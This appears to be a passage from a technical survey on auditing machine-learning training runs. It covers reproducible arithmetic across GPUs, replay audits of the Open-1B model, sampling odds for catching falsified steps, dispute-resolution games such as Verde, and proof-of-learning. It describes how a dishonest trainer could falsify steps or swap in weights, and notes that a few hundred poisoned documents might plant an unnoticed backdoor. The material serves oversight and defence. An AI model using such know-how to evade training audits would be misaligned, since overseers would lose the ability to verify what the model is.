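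With the log, an auditor can replay the training steps exactly as if the text had been an ordinary dataset. The replay doesn't show that the model wrote the text, since a trainer could have added answers from elsewhere. If generation is deterministic, the auditor can check this by regenerating some answers from the recorded weights and seeds, inserting the logged tool replies at the right places. The auditor has to trust the tool replies unless whoever supplied them also signed them.

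## Getting the same bits on different hardware

An auditor outside the company that trained a model usually has different chips, so the settings that make a run repeat on one cluster aren't enough. The trainer can make the run repeatable on other chips by making every chip round at the same points, by recording how its own chip rounded, or by using numbers whose sums need no rounding. Each method has to be in place before training starts. If the trainer used none of them, the auditor has to imitate the trainer's chip in software, which researchers have so far done only for single matrix products.

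### One order and one set of conventions

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduced RepOps, a library of neural-network operations that produce identical bits on different hardware. Gensyn later used RepOps to train Open-1B.

RepOps adds the terms of every sum in the same order on every chip. A GPU can still do much of the work in parallel, because each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum. Each sum can go to a different thread, which adds the terms from first to last. *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025), which describes a similar library from Microsoft Research, counts the sums in ResNet-50, an image classifier. Several of its layers compute 802,816 sums for a single image, enough to keep all 6,912 cores of an A100 GPU busy. Adding in sequence is slow only when there are few sums, as with the loss, which is one long sum over the batch. For such cases, RepDL offers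 a second fixed order that adds the numbers in pairs.

Even when the order of operations is fixed, two chips can produce different results if they round at different points. Donaghy and colleagues explain how RepOps removes the other differences. It never uses fused multiply-add. The version for ordinary processors switches fusion off in the compiler, and the GPU version calls separate multiply and add instructions. Apple's GPUs turn subnormal numbers into zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do the same. In general, it limits every chip to what the least capable one can do. Turning subnormal numbers into zero loses little, because in the formats Open-1B mostly uses, only extremely small numbers are subnormal.

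RepOps replaces each platform's own random number generator with a *counter-based* one, which computes the number at position $i$ directly from the seed and $i$. The five-millionth weight then gets the same starting value on any chip, however the program divides the work. Srivastava and colleagues found that PyTorch's own generator, given the same seed, produced the same numbers on five types of GPU as long as the program requested at most 40,960 at a time. When it requested 40,961, one type of GPU produced different numbers. The team therefore generated the numbers in blocks of 40,960 or fewer and joined the blocks together.

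RepDL makes some of these choices differently. It keeps the fused instruction, which is faster and more accurate. It also requires *correct rounding* for functions such as the exponential and the logarithm, meaning that the result is the exact value rounded once. Ordinary mathematical libraries don't promise this, and the GNU and Intel versions of the logarithm can disagree. Formulas are another source of trouble. Batch normalization, a common operation that rescales a layer's numbers, computes

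$$\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\cdot w + b ,$$

but some programs compute $w/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$ first and multiply it by $x-\mu$. These are equal for real numbers but may round differently, so RepDL gives each version its own name.

Either library can make a run reproducible, but an auditor can't use one to check a run made with the other because their results can differ. In the earlier three-digit example, $1.23\times1.23-1.51$, RepDL's convention gives 0.0029 and RepOps' gives 0. The recipe therefore has to name the library and its version. RepDL supports only 32-bit numbers, and its home page, Microsoft's *RepDL*, describes it as a research project not intended for production.

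Arun and colleagues measured an overhead below 30% for large matrix products, and about 60% for running or training a Llama model with a billion weights on an A100. Rhyner and colleagues reported a much larger slowdown for Open-1B, at 5.2 to 6.8 times the runtime of ordinary 16-bit training. The choice of baseline probably explains much of the gap. Ordinary 16-bit training does most of its arithmetic on tensor cores, which round differently on different chips, and no library can change how they round. According to *Hawkeye*, tensor cores are at least ten times as fast as a GPU's general-purpose cores for some calculations.

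Programs can easily use tensor cores by accident. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports that recent NVIDIA GPUs typically send even "32-bit" matrix products to them, after shortening the inputs. PyTorch has a switch to prevent this, but it doesn't affect kernels written in Triton, a popular language for GPU programs. The paper's own Triton kernels, which run trained models, use only the general-purpose cores and a fixed order of operations. On seven test matrix products, they gave identical bits on an A100, an L40S and an H100. With NVIDIA's library, every product differed between at least two of the three GPUs.

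The same paper describes a mismatch caused by different inputs rather than by arithmetic. One model's standard prompt format includes the current date, so tests that ran past midnight gave different GPUs different prompts, and up to 37.6% of the prompts produced diverging answers. An auditor should compare hashes of the inputs before attributing a mismatch to the hardware.

### Recording how the trainer rounded

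In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues proposed letting each GPU keep its own order of addition. They train in 64-bit arithmetic and round the output of every layer to 32 bits, in both the forward and the backward pass. The 64-bit results from two GPUs then usually differ only in the last digits, and rounding removes the difference.

Occasionally, rounding to 32 bits gives the trainer and the auditor different values. For example, suppose we count the gap between neighbouring 32-bit values as 1, so that those values are the whole numbers. If the trainer's GPU computes 7.5001 and the auditor's computes 7.4999, the trainer rounds to 8 and the auditor to 7, and the two runs drift apart from then on. The trainer can prevent this by logging that it rounded up. The auditor, who rounded down, then switches from 7 to 8.

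But the auditor can't follow every recorded direction. Suppose the trainer gets 6.9999 and the auditor 7.0001. Both round to 7, although the trainer goes up and the auditor goes down. If the log said "up", the auditor would move to 8 and create an error where there was none. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when the value lies more than a threshold $\tau$ from the whole number it rounds to, and otherwise writes "ignore". With $\tau = 0.3$, the three possible cases look like this:

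| Trainer's value | Auditor's value | Log entry | Auditor's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5001, rounds to 8 | 7.4999, rounds to 7 | Up | Changes 7 to 8 |
| 7.3501, rounds to 7 | 7.3499, rounds to 7 | Down | Keeps 7, which was already rounded down |
| 6.9999, rounds to 7 | 7.0001, rounds to 7 | Ignore | Keeps 7 |

With this threshold, the scheme works as long as the two GPUs' values differ by less than 0.2. If they differ by more, the trainer's value could fall below the threshold even though the two values lie on opposite sides of 7.5.

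Srivastava and colleagues chose the thresholds by comparing GPUs on random inputs, so the guarantee depends on those tests having found the largest differences. They set the threshold at 0.305 for convolutions, which add up many products, and at 0.499 for normalization layers, where GPUs hardly differ. A higher threshold makes the log compress better. If the discarded digits are spread evenly, a threshold of 0.305 records a direction for about 39% of values, while 0.499 records one for only 0.2%.

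They tested every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs (an A40, a Titan XP and an RTX 2080 Ti) as trainer and auditor. The tasks were training ResNet-50, with 23 million weights, from scratch for 100 passes over CIFAR-10, and adapting GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, to the works of Shakespeare. The auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly in every pairing, but not when the auditor rounded and ignored the log.

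A step of GPT-2 training took 8 seconds without rounding or logging, 11 seconds for the trainer and 13.5 seconds for the auditor. For ResNet-50, the times were 24, 28 and 31 seconds. Training in 64-bit arithmetic is itself slow, which the team lists as a limitation of the method.

Storage is the larger problem. Each log entry is "up", "down" or "ignore", and five of them fit into one byte. After further compression, the log took 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 96 for ResNet-50. The full ResNet-50 run had 78,125 steps, so its log took about 7.5 terabytes, while the model's weights take less than 0.1 gigabytes. The auditor made only about 25 corrections per step among some 456 million logged values, but nobody knows in advance which entries will be needed. Rounding more coarsely, with five fewer binary digits, left nothing to correct in either task. But coarser rounding only makes mismatches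 rarer, so a longer run could still need the log.

A dishonest trainer could also exploit the log by choosing directions near the midpoints to generate many slightly different models, then keeping the one with a property they want. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a small risk. In their experiments, differences between GPUs moved the final weights by a distance of about 1.1, while a different data order moved them by 133, so a client who accepts any data order has already given the trainer far more choice. The published correction rule does have a gap, though, because it makes the auditor follow the log wherever the directions disagree, even if the auditor's value is 7.8 and the log records "down". An auditor should also check that the value is close to a midpoint. With that check, even a manipulated log only describes a run with slightly larger rounding errors than normal, and a theorem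 that allows for errors of that size would still cover it.

The tests used single GPUs and small models, and later work has mostly used other methods. Arun and colleagues returned to fixed orders in 2025. In 2026, Srivastava and Boneh helped write *Hawkeye*, which cites the amount of storage the logs need as a reason to look for an alternative.

### Making the sum exact

If a sum never rounds, neither the order of addition nor the chip's way of rounding can affect it. Programmers have long been able to avoid rounding by using an accumulator wide enough for any number the format can hold, but such methods can make a matrix product up to 16 times slower. Rhyner and colleagues found in November 2026 that 4-bit training mostly doesn't need them, because the ordinary 32-bit accumulator is already wide enough. Their system, CertiSum, checks where this holds and recomputes the rest.

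The format, MXFP4, has very few possible values. Apart from the sign, each number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, multiplied by a power of two that it shares with the other 31 numbers in its block. Counted in halves of that scale, every number is an integer no larger than 12, so a product of two is at most 144. If the scale varies within a row, CertiSum counts in halves of the smallest one. For rows of integers $a_k$ and $b_k$, the sum is exact in any order if

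$$T=\sum_k |a_k b_k| < 2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216 .$$

This works because a 32-bit floating-point number can store every integer of up to 24 binary digits exactly. Any partial sum, whichever terms it contains, lies between $-T$ and $T$, so the chip never has to round. Checking only the final total wouldn't be enough, because large terms could cancel after an earlier partial sum had already been rounded. A separate check keeps the common unit within the range that 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent.

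If all blocks in a row have the same scale, 4,096 products add up to at most $4{,}096 \times 144 = 589{,}824$, which is well under the limit. If the scales vary so that most products are 32 times as large when counted in the smallest unit, the bound rises to $32 \times 589{,}824 = 18{,}874{,}368$, which is over the limit. The actual sum may still be exact, but we can't prove it with this bound.

Computing $T$ for every entry would take as much work as the matrix product itself, so CertiSum tries cheaper tests first:

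1. While converting each row to 4 bits, it records the total $L$ of the absolute values, the largest value $M$ and the sum of squares $Q$. For two rows $a$ and $b$, $T$ can't exceed the smallest of $L_aM_b$, $M_aL_b$ and $\sqrt{Q_aQ_b}$. This takes a few operations per entry, however long the rows are.
2. If that bound is too large, it computes the same kind of bound for each block of 32 numbers and adds up the results, which gives a tighter limit.
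3. If this also fails, it runs the fast matrix product on the absolute values, which gives $T$ apart from a small rounding allowance.
4. If no test succeeds, it recomputes the entry exactly, by adding short stretches separately, by using 64-bit numbers, or by using integers of several machine words.

The result must not depend on how the work is divided among GPUs. CertiSum therefore assigns numbers to blocks by their position in the whole matrix instead of their position on one GPU. It also keeps each GPU's partial sum exact until all the partial sums have been combined. If one GPU held 16,777,217 and another held −16,777,216, rounding the first to 32-bit floating point before adding would give 0 instead of 1. Attention's last step divides one sum by another, so CertiSum computes both sums exactly and rounds the quotient once.

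Attention and nearly all products that compute weight gradients skip the fast path and go straight to exact kernels, which do 46 to 68% of a training step's matrix arithmetic. The fast path is therefore less common than the earlier figure suggests, which was that 99.2% of the matrix results need at most 24 digits.

Rhyner and colleagues trained for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200. The runs differed from the first step with ordinary kernels, but with CertiSum they had identical losses at every step and identical final weights and optimizer states. The run on AMD chips that changed its layout every 40 steps also matched an uninterrupted run on one GPU bit for bit. The comparison between vendors was less demanding, because even its four-GPU runs used a layout that never splits a sum between GPUs.

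At the larger input sizes, training steps took 11.8 to 60.5% longer with CertiSum than with a similar 4-bit program that rounds normally, and at smaller sizes they took 15.4 to 77.3% longer. Profiled steps also took 16 to 22% longer on program code than on web text. At the larger sizes, CertiSum still ranged from about as fast as ordinary 16-bit training to 1.24 times faster, because 4-bit arithmetic saves so much time. All these timings come from AMD chips.

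The proof of exactness assumes that a tensor core keeps at least 24 binary digits while it adds a group of products. Otherwise the core could lose digits from a sum that would have fit. Rhyner and colleagues say this assumption needs testing on each kind of chip. The H100's native 8-bit instruction, which keeps 13 binary places, would fail a requirement like this.

Exact sums don't cover the exponential in attention, the optimizer's update or the random draws, which aren't sums of 4-bit products, so the team had to make each of them agree across hardware separately, partly with shared lookup tables. Once that is done, a theorem's rounding allowance is simpler to work out, because each matrix result has error from converting its inputs to 4 bits and from the final rounding, but none from the thousands of additions in between.

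### Imitating the trainer's chip

If the trainer used ordinary kernels, an auditor without the same GPU can try to reproduce that GPU's results on other hardware. *Hawkeye* does this on a CPU for matrix products from three generations of NVIDIA GPUs.

*Hawkeye* tests how a tensor core groups its additions by putting large numbers that cancel in some positions and tiny numbers in the others. If the result is the same as with zeros in place of the large numbers, the core must have cancelled the large numbers before adding the tiny ones. Repeating this test for every subset of positions reveals the full grouping. To find how many digits the core keeps, *Hawkeye* has it add 1, −1 and $2^{-c}$, increasing $c$ until the result is zero. Similar tests show whether the core rounds or cuts off the remaining digits, and how it treats subnormal numbers.

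The resulting simulator matched the hardware on all 100,000 random products of 16-by-16 matrices. Neither these tests nor those of Khattak and Mikaitis can cover every input, and such reconstructions are sometimes wrong. An earlier study reported that AMD's MI100 keeps three extra digits when it lines up products, but Khattak and colleagues found that the chip adds each group exactly.

A model of the chip also leaves out how the program arranges its sums. For one product of four-number rows, *Hawkeye* reports 0 from an L40S and 0.0020 from an A100, even though its tests found the same structure in both generations. The kernels may have arranged the sum differently. *Hawkeye* checked its simulators against kernels written for the purpose, while most training programs use a vendor's library, which determines where long sums are split.

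Yang and colleagues ran NVIDIA's cuBLAS on many matrix sizes and recorded each kernel's choices, such as which tensor-core instruction it uses and where it splits the sum. They then wrote open kernels that make the same choices. On three recent NVIDIA GPUs, these matched cuBLAS bit for bit in every test except those affected by a bug the team found in cuBLAS. The open kernels still need an NVIDIA GPU. An auditor without one would have to combine the recorded choices with a simulator such as *Hawkeye*'s, and neither paper does this.

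Simulation is also slow. *Hawkeye* took between 41 and 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on a laptop-class processor. One training step of Open-1B involves as much arithmetic as about 330,000 such products, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight and token, so simulating it at that speed would take roughly half a year. The code isn't optimized, and an auditor could check a few products instead of a whole step. Attention and convolutions would need further reconstruction.

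Yang and colleagues also built a tool that compares two compiled kernels without running them. It reads the GPU instructions, reconstructs the tree of additions behind each output, and accepts the kernels as equivalent only if the trees match. It is designed never to accept two kernels that give different bits, but it sometimes rejects two that give the same bits. An autotuner can use it to search for the fastest kernel among those that give the same answer. One version handles NVIDIA instructions and another handles AMD's, but neither compares kernels across vendors, so the tool can't show that an AMD chip will give the same bits as an NVIDIA chip. It also can't detect changes the vendor's assembler makes afterwards, which may include rearranging additions.

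The table compares the methods from the point of view of someone who has to check a run.

| Method | Guarantee | Reported cost | Largest test | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order and conventions (RepOps) | Same bits on every supported chip, if its basic arithmetic follows IEEE 754 | About 60% more time for a billion-weight Llama; 5.2 to 6.8 times the runtime of 16-bit training for Open-1B | Full training of a model with 1.61 billion weights | The same library and a supported processor or GPU |
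| Rounding log | Same bits, if two GPUs never differ by more than the threshold allows | 1.2 to 1.4 times the trainer's time, 1.3 to 1.7 times the auditor's, and about 20 to 96 MB per step | Full training with 23 million weights; adapting a model with 117 million | The whole log and a GPU that can train in 64-bit arithmetic |
| Exact sums (CertiSum) | Same bits in any order and layout, if the chip keeps 24 digits and all other operations agree | 11.8 to 60.5% more time at larger input sizes, 15.4 to 77.3% at smaller ones | 200 steps with 8 billion weights | The same software and a chip that passes the digit test |
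| Simulated tensor cores | Same bits as the original matrix product, as far as random tests can show | None for the trainer; 41 to 53 seconds per large product for the verifier | Single matrix products | The GPU model, the order in which the kernel added, and a lot of time |

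## Auditing a run that can be replayed bit for bit

If a training step gives the same bits on different chips, an outsider can check it by loading the recorded state, repeating the step and comparing hashes. Donaghy and colleagues built Open-1B for this kind of audit. They trained it on 48 H100 GPUs, eight in each of six machines, and released a program that repeats any step on a single NVIDIA GPU, Apple computer or ordinary processor. To get the same result, the single device has to do the same arithmetic as the cluster, process the same passages and add up the 48 GPUs' gradients in the same order.

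### A data stream that ignores the number of GPUs

Open-1B's loader arranges the training text in one numbered sequence that doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. One random-number generator picks the source of the next document (general web pages, educational pages, code or mathematics). Others shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. Their seeds depend only on constants of the run. The loader joins the documents end to end and cuts the result into passages of 4,097 tokens, one more than the model reads at once, because the model has to predict the token after each one it reads.

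Each step uses the next block of passages, which contains 1,152 passages in the main phase. With $R$ GPUs, passage $m$ goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder when $m$ is divided by $R$. On 48 GPUs, each gets 24 passages per step. On 24 GPUs, each would get 48, but the step would still use the same 1,152 passages.

The gradient sum still depends on the layout, so an auditor's machine has to imitate the original 48 GPUs. If a failure had forced the trainers to continue on four machines, the auditor would have to know at which step that happened.

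### Adding 48 gradients in a fixed order

The program adds the gradients in three stages. First, each GPU processes its 24 passages in six groups of four and adds up the six gradients in order.

Next, the eight GPUs in each machine combine their results. NVIDIA's communication library would add them in an order that depends on the layout, so Donaghy and colleagues replaced the library's sum with their own. Each GPU sums one eighth of the gradient. The GPUs first send each other the pieces they need, without doing any arithmetic, and then each adds up the eight contributions to its piece in order, from GPU 0 to GPU 7. The team found that a sum on a single device agreed with NVIDIA's version to about one part in $10^{11}$, but even a difference that small changes the hash.

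Finally, the six machines combine their gradients $r_0$ to $r_5$ in pairs:

$$((r_0+r_1)+(r_2+r_3))+(r_4+r_5).$$

To see why the auditor must copy this grouping, suppose the arithmetic keeps three significant digits and, for one weight, machine 0 contributes 100 and each other machine contributes 0.4.

| Stage | Additions | Stored results |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of machines | 100 + 0.4, 0.4 + 0.4, 0.4 + 0.4 | 100, 0.8, 0.8 |
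| First four machines | 100 + 0.8 | 101 |
| All six machines | 101 + 0.8 | 102 |

An auditor who added from left to right would get 100, because each 0.4 would be rounded away, and would then accuse an honest trainer.

The replay program computes one machine's gradient at a time and merges two blocks as soon as they are the same size. After machine 2, it holds $r_0+r_1$ and $r_2$. When $r_3$ arrives, it merges twice and has one block of four. After machine 5, it has a block of four and a block of two, and it adds them. It needs to store at most three full gradients at once instead of six, and it can keep the idle ones on disk.

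With seven machines, three blocks would remain at the end and their order would matter. The paper's description of that case contradicts itself, so an auditor would have to follow the code.

### The hash and the replay

During training, the team used the hashes that the cluster recorded at every step to check restarts. The run restarted six times, each time from the latest checkpoint, and after each restart the team compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those recorded the first time.

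An audit of one step goes as follows:

1. Load the state before the step and check it against the published hash.
2. Rebuild the step's passages from the dataset and the seed.
3. Act as each of the 48 GPUs in turn, and combine the gradients in the order described above.
4. Apply the optimizer, hash the result and compare it with the published hash for this step.

Open-1B's software processed 42,100 tokens per second on eight H100s with hashing turned off. At an eighth of that speed, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a main-phase step and about two years and five months to replay the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check individual steps.

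The release includes a checkpoint only every 100 steps. At about 16 gigabytes per state, these checkpoints take up about 13 terabytes, whereas all 80,957 states would take up about 1.3 petabytes. An auditor checking step 4,150 must start from the checkpoint at step 4,100 and repeat 50 steps, unless someone supplies the state after step 4,149. Anyone could supply it, since the auditor can check it against the published hash. The original cluster could rebuild that state in about 23 minutes.

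### What auditability cost

Donaghy and colleagues compared Open-1B's software with ordinary 16-bit PyTorch, using the same architecture, data order and batch size. They measured their software with and without hashing.

| Machines | PyTorch, tokens per second | Slowdown without hashing | Slowdown with hashing | Share of time spent on hashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 6.8× | 7.2× | 4.9% |
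| 2 | 534,000 | 6.5× | 7.1× | 9.3% |
| 4 | 923,000 | 5.8× | 7.0× | 16.7% |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 5.2× | 6.7× | 21.4% |

The team's headline slowdowns of 5.2 to 6.8 times leave out the hashing that the audit needs. With hashing, the slowdown is close to seven times at every size. Hashing takes about 6 seconds per step however many machines there are, because each GPU always hashes an eighth of the model. The batch size is fixed, so adding machines shortens the rest of the step and hashing takes up a larger share of the total time. The team computed the hashes on CPUs and expects that moving this work to the GPUs would eliminate nearly all of the added time.

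The gap without hashing narrows largely because the cluster's slow network slowed PyTorch more than it slowed Open-1B, whose kernels are slower. On a faster network, the six-machine figure would probably be closer to the one-machine figure. Adding in a fixed order also slows communication. In a separate test, combining gradients across six machines took 2.8 seconds per operation, compared with 0.8 seconds for NVIDIA's library. Across two machines, the difference was only 13%.

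The comparison is also between 8-bit and 16-bit training. With both at 16 bits, the reproducible version was 12.2 times slower on one machine. Partly for this reason, Open-1B uses 8-bit integers for most of its matrix products. Integer sums are exact in any order as long as the total doesn't overflow, so the program can use the fast tensor cores. A sum of 2,048 products of 8-bit integers can't exceed about 34 million, well below the 32-bit limit of about 2 billion. The program uses 64-bit integers for the query gradients in attention.

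The 8-bit format affected the model itself. By the end of training, a gap of about 0.2 had opened between Open-1B's training loss and that of the 16-bit PyTorch version, as much as Open-1B's held-out loss fell over its last 350 billion tokens. Open-1B was also trained on only a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, partly because training was so slow. On a set of benchmarks, Open-1B averaged 25.4 and OLMo 2 1B averaged 31.9.

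### How many steps an auditor should check

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, give the exact odds that a random audit finds a false step. If $k$ of $N$ steps are false and the auditor checks $s$ different steps at random, the probability of catching at least one is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}} .$$

When $s$ is a small part of $N$, this is close to $1-(1-k/N)^s$. If 1% of the steps are false, 299 checks are enough for a 95% chance of catching at least one, since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. If only one step is false, the exact formula reduces to $s/N$, and the auditor has to check 95% of the run for the same chance.

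The table applies this to Open-1B's 80,957 steps. (That is fewer than the roughly 85,000 steps that 400 billion tokens would take at the main-phase batch size of 4.72 million tokens, because the last tenth of the run used batches twice that size.) The times are for an auditor who has the starting state for every check.

| False steps | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
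| 810 (1%) | 299 | 3 days |
| 100 | about 2,390 | 26 days |
| 10 | about 21,000 | 7 to 8 months |
| 1 | 76,910 | 2 years and 3 months |

An auditor who has only the released checkpoints needs much more compute for a small audit. A random step falls on average about 50 steps after the preceding checkpoint, so checking 299 random steps means replaying about 15,000 steps, which takes five and a half months on one H100. Checking only the first step after each checkpoint would take little compute, but a dishonest trainer would cheat on other steps.

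The 1% case is reassuring only if a dishonest trainer needs many false steps, but one false step can be enough. Suppose a trainer follows the recipe up to step 80,000, replaces the weights with those of a different model, which may have been trained for months on secret data, and then follows the recipe again. Every later step is a correct calculation from the state before it, as Xia and colleagues point out, so a check of any step but the false one will pass.

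Someone who compared neighbouring checkpoints or looked at the loss curve would probably notice a jump this crude. Xia and colleagues tested whether an auditor can use such signals to choose which steps to check. They ranked steps by how much the reported loss changed and how far the weights moved, and checked the highest-ranked steps more often. In fine-tuning runs of 200 steps on a model with 7 billion weights, they set the learning rate four times too high at five steps. The top 15% of the ranking contained three of those five steps in every run. When they skipped five updates instead, the top 15% contained one of the skipped steps in one run and none in the other two.

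In complete audits of a smaller model, the ranking cut the audit time by 49% and 67% for two cases with a wrong learning rate, but increased it by 38% for skipped updates. The researchers chose the sampling budgets for these audits knowing which steps were false. A real auditor wouldn't know this, and a dishonest trainer could report numbers that look smooth, so the auditor should always choose some steps completely at random.

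The trainer must not know in advance which steps the auditor will check. Otherwise, the trainer could falsify only the unchecked steps, or prepare several records and submit one that would pass. In Xia and colleagues' protocol, the trainer first commits to the whole record, and then a public source of random numbers determines which steps the auditor checks. Open-1B's hashes are public, but an auditor should still save a copy of them before choosing steps.

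Xia and colleagues also ran a full audit on a fine-tuned 7-billion-weight model. They falsified three of 100 steps and drew ten at random to check. Seven passed, and the eighth failed because its update size was recorded as zero when it was really 0.085. Although checkpoints were only five steps apart, the auditor had to replay 34 steps to check those eight. Recording the hashes added less than 1% to the training time, largely because this kind of fine-tuning changes only a small set of added weights. Deterministic kernels added 13 to 77%, depending on the model and input length. Unlike Open-1B's auditors, the auditor needed the same type of GPU as the trainer.

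Volunteers who pick steps independently will duplicate a lot of work. After 80,957 random checks, about 37% of Open-1B's steps would still be unchecked, and covering all of them would take around 960,000 checks. A shared list of unclaimed steps would avoid this, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had replayed the claimed ones. The expected hashes are public, so a volunteer can report a match without replaying anything. A report of a mismatch is more useful, since anyone who doubts it can repeat that step.

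### Settling a dispute with little computation

Open-1B's published hashes let an auditor find a false step directly. But trainers often publish only one value for the whole run, such as the root of a Merkle tree of checkpoints. If an auditor repeats the run and gets a different root, a third party needs a way to decide who is right with little computation.

Srivastava and colleagues adapted a game that Teutsch and Reitwießner had designed for blockchains. The two parties compare the hashes below the root, then those below the first branch that differs, and so on until they reach two neighbouring checkpoints where they agree on the earlier and disagree on the later. A judge then has to examine only the work between those two checkpoints. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash in time loses.

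This works like an ordinary binary search. Suppose two records of Open-1B's run first differ at step 50,000. The parties compare their hashes after step 40,478 and find that they match, so the first difference must come later. The hashes differ after step 60,717 and after step 50,597, then match after step 45,537. Each comparison halves the interval that contains the first difference. A run of 80,957 steps needs 17 rounds, because 80,957 is between $2^{16}$ (65,536) and $2^{17}$ (131,072).

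The game saves work only for the judge. The auditor still has to repeat the whole run, or at least everything up to the first difference. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a client could hire two competing training services to audit each other.

Their tree contains hashes of the weights only, which could mislead the judge when the optimizer is one such as AdamW. A trainer could falsify the optimizer's running averages at one step without changing the weights until the next. The parties would then enter the disputed step with equal weights but different averages. The hash has to cover the optimizer state too, as it does in Open-1B and Verde.

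### Verde

A referee who repeats even one training step of a large model needs enough memory to train it. Verde, a protocol by Arun and colleagues, therefore continues the search within the step until only one operation is in dispute. It is a form of *refereed delegation*, in which a client gives the same job to several providers and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement.

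Verde's first phase finds the step. To avoid storing and hashing every state, each provider saves only $N$ evenly spaced checkpoints. When the referee finds the first interval in which the records disagree, the providers rerun that interval and save $N$ checkpoints within it, and so on. The repeated work is at most

$$\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{N^2}+\frac{1}{N^3}+\dots=\frac{1}{N-1}$$

of the original run, which is 5.3% for $N=20$ and 1% for $N=100$. For a run as long as Open-1B's, this takes four rounds or three, respectively, instead of 17. For a model with 8 billion 32-bit weights, the weights in 20 checkpoints fill a few hundred gigabytes, and those in 100 fill a few terabytes. Saving AdamW's averages as well would triple this.

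The second phase finds the operation. The providers list every operation in the disputed step, from the forward pass through the backward pass to the update. Each entry names the operation, says where its inputs come from, and gives the hashes of its inputs and outputs. A Merkle tree over these entries produces the step's hash from the first phase, so a provider can't switch to a different list in the second phase. The referee looks for the first entry where the lists differ, and then does one of three things:

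- If the entries name different operations or connections, the referee checks which one matches the client's model.
- If they give different inputs, the referee asks for proof of where the input came from. A weight must belong to the checkpoint on which both providers agreed. The output of an earlier operation must match that operation's entry, which is the same in both lists.
- If they agree on the inputs but give different outputs, the referee repeats the operation.

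Only the last case requires numerical work. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The largest operation in most language models, the comparison of queries with keys in attention, can be split into smaller products that each need only dozens of megabytes. In their plain-language summary, Arun and colleagues suggest that a jury of verifiers or a program on a blockchain could act as referee. The blockchain version still needs work because Ethereum's programs have no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

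Verde guarantees that the client accepts the right result if at least one provider is honest. If all are dishonest and give different answers, the referee exposes all but one and accepts a false result. If they all give the same false answer, there is no dispute. Two honest companies that rent the same data centre could also share a fault. Arun and colleagues therefore think the method needs many independent providers and payments that reward them for finding errors.

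The main drawback is that at least two providers have to do the whole training run. With the overhead that Arun and colleagues measured for training the billion-weight Llama model on an A100 GPU, two providers would together do about 3.3 times the work of one ordinary run. On the older T4 GPU, reproducible training took 374% longer, for a total of about 9.5 times. Those tests used single GPUs and 32-bit numbers. With Open-1B's slowdown on six machines, two complete runs would take about 13 times the work of one ordinary run. Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself.

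Competing providers can also help to judge a model whose training nobody recorded. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) shows how a client can use two providers, one of them honest, to find out which of two models has the lower error. The client has to look up the correct answer for only one input.

### What a completed audit establishes

The run's final hash commits the trainer to a record of the training steps, so anyone who finds a false step can hold the trainer to that record. A trainer can compute a hash for any record, true or false. Donaghy and colleagues write that the hash "definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared", but proving this also requires others to replay the steps.

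To fully establish the origin link, auditors have to generate the initial weights from the seed, replay every step, check that each step starts from the state where the previous one ended, and compare the last state with the file that users download. If they check only a random sample of steps, the 95% is the chance of catching a trainer who falsified a given number of steps. It isn't the probability that the trainer was honest, and it isn't enough for a theorem that requires every step to be correct.

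A full replay can also confirm some of a theorem's assumptions, such as the number of steps, the step sizes and the number of times each document was used. Open-1B's training used 89% of each source, so no document was repeated. A theorem about a single pass over the data could rely on that, although the near-duplicates between the two web collections would still be a problem.

All the auditors depend on one library, RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues call "proprietary". The program that reports whether a step matches also comes from the company that trained the model. A dishonest company could distribute a program that always reports a match, but auditors can guard against this by computing the hashes with their own tools. If RepOps contains a mistake, every replay will repeat it. To check for this, other people would need to write a separate implementation from a public description of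 the order of operations and the rounding rules. If both implementations produced the same hashes, such a mistake would be much less likely.

An audit also can't show that the training data is harmless. Xia and colleagues' protocol doesn't aim to address harmful data that the trainer openly committed to. Donaghy and colleagues write that an auditor can be certain which biases may be present in the model, but this is true only in the sense that the auditor knows which documents were used. The collection contains 332 million documents, and a few hundred of them might be enough to plant a backdoor that nobody notices.

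The audit does make such a backdoor easier to investigate later. If someone finds a suspicious web page in the collection, they can use the data stream to find which step, if any, used it. Investigators could then load the last checkpoint before that step and train from there with and without the page to see what it changed.

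## Checking a run by approximate replay: proof-of-learning

Most trainers use ordinary kernels, so an outsider who replays one of their steps on another kind of GPU gets slightly different weights. In *proof-of-learning*, the trainer keeps a record of the run, and a verifier repeats parts of it and accepts the results if they are close enough to the recorded ones. This avoids a slowdown like Open-1B's, but someone has to set the tolerance.

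### The record and the replay

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted a way to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and to check training that an owner had handed to other people's machines. Their record has four parts:

- the weights, saved every $k$ steps
- the list of training examples in each batch
- a hash of those examples
- the hyperparameters and other settings, such as the optimizer

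The trainer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date.

The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the trainer claims to have drawn them at random, a statistical test compares each layer with the declared distribution. The test is sensitive to training. A small image classifier failed it after seven steps on average, and a larger one after a single step. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs its own record.

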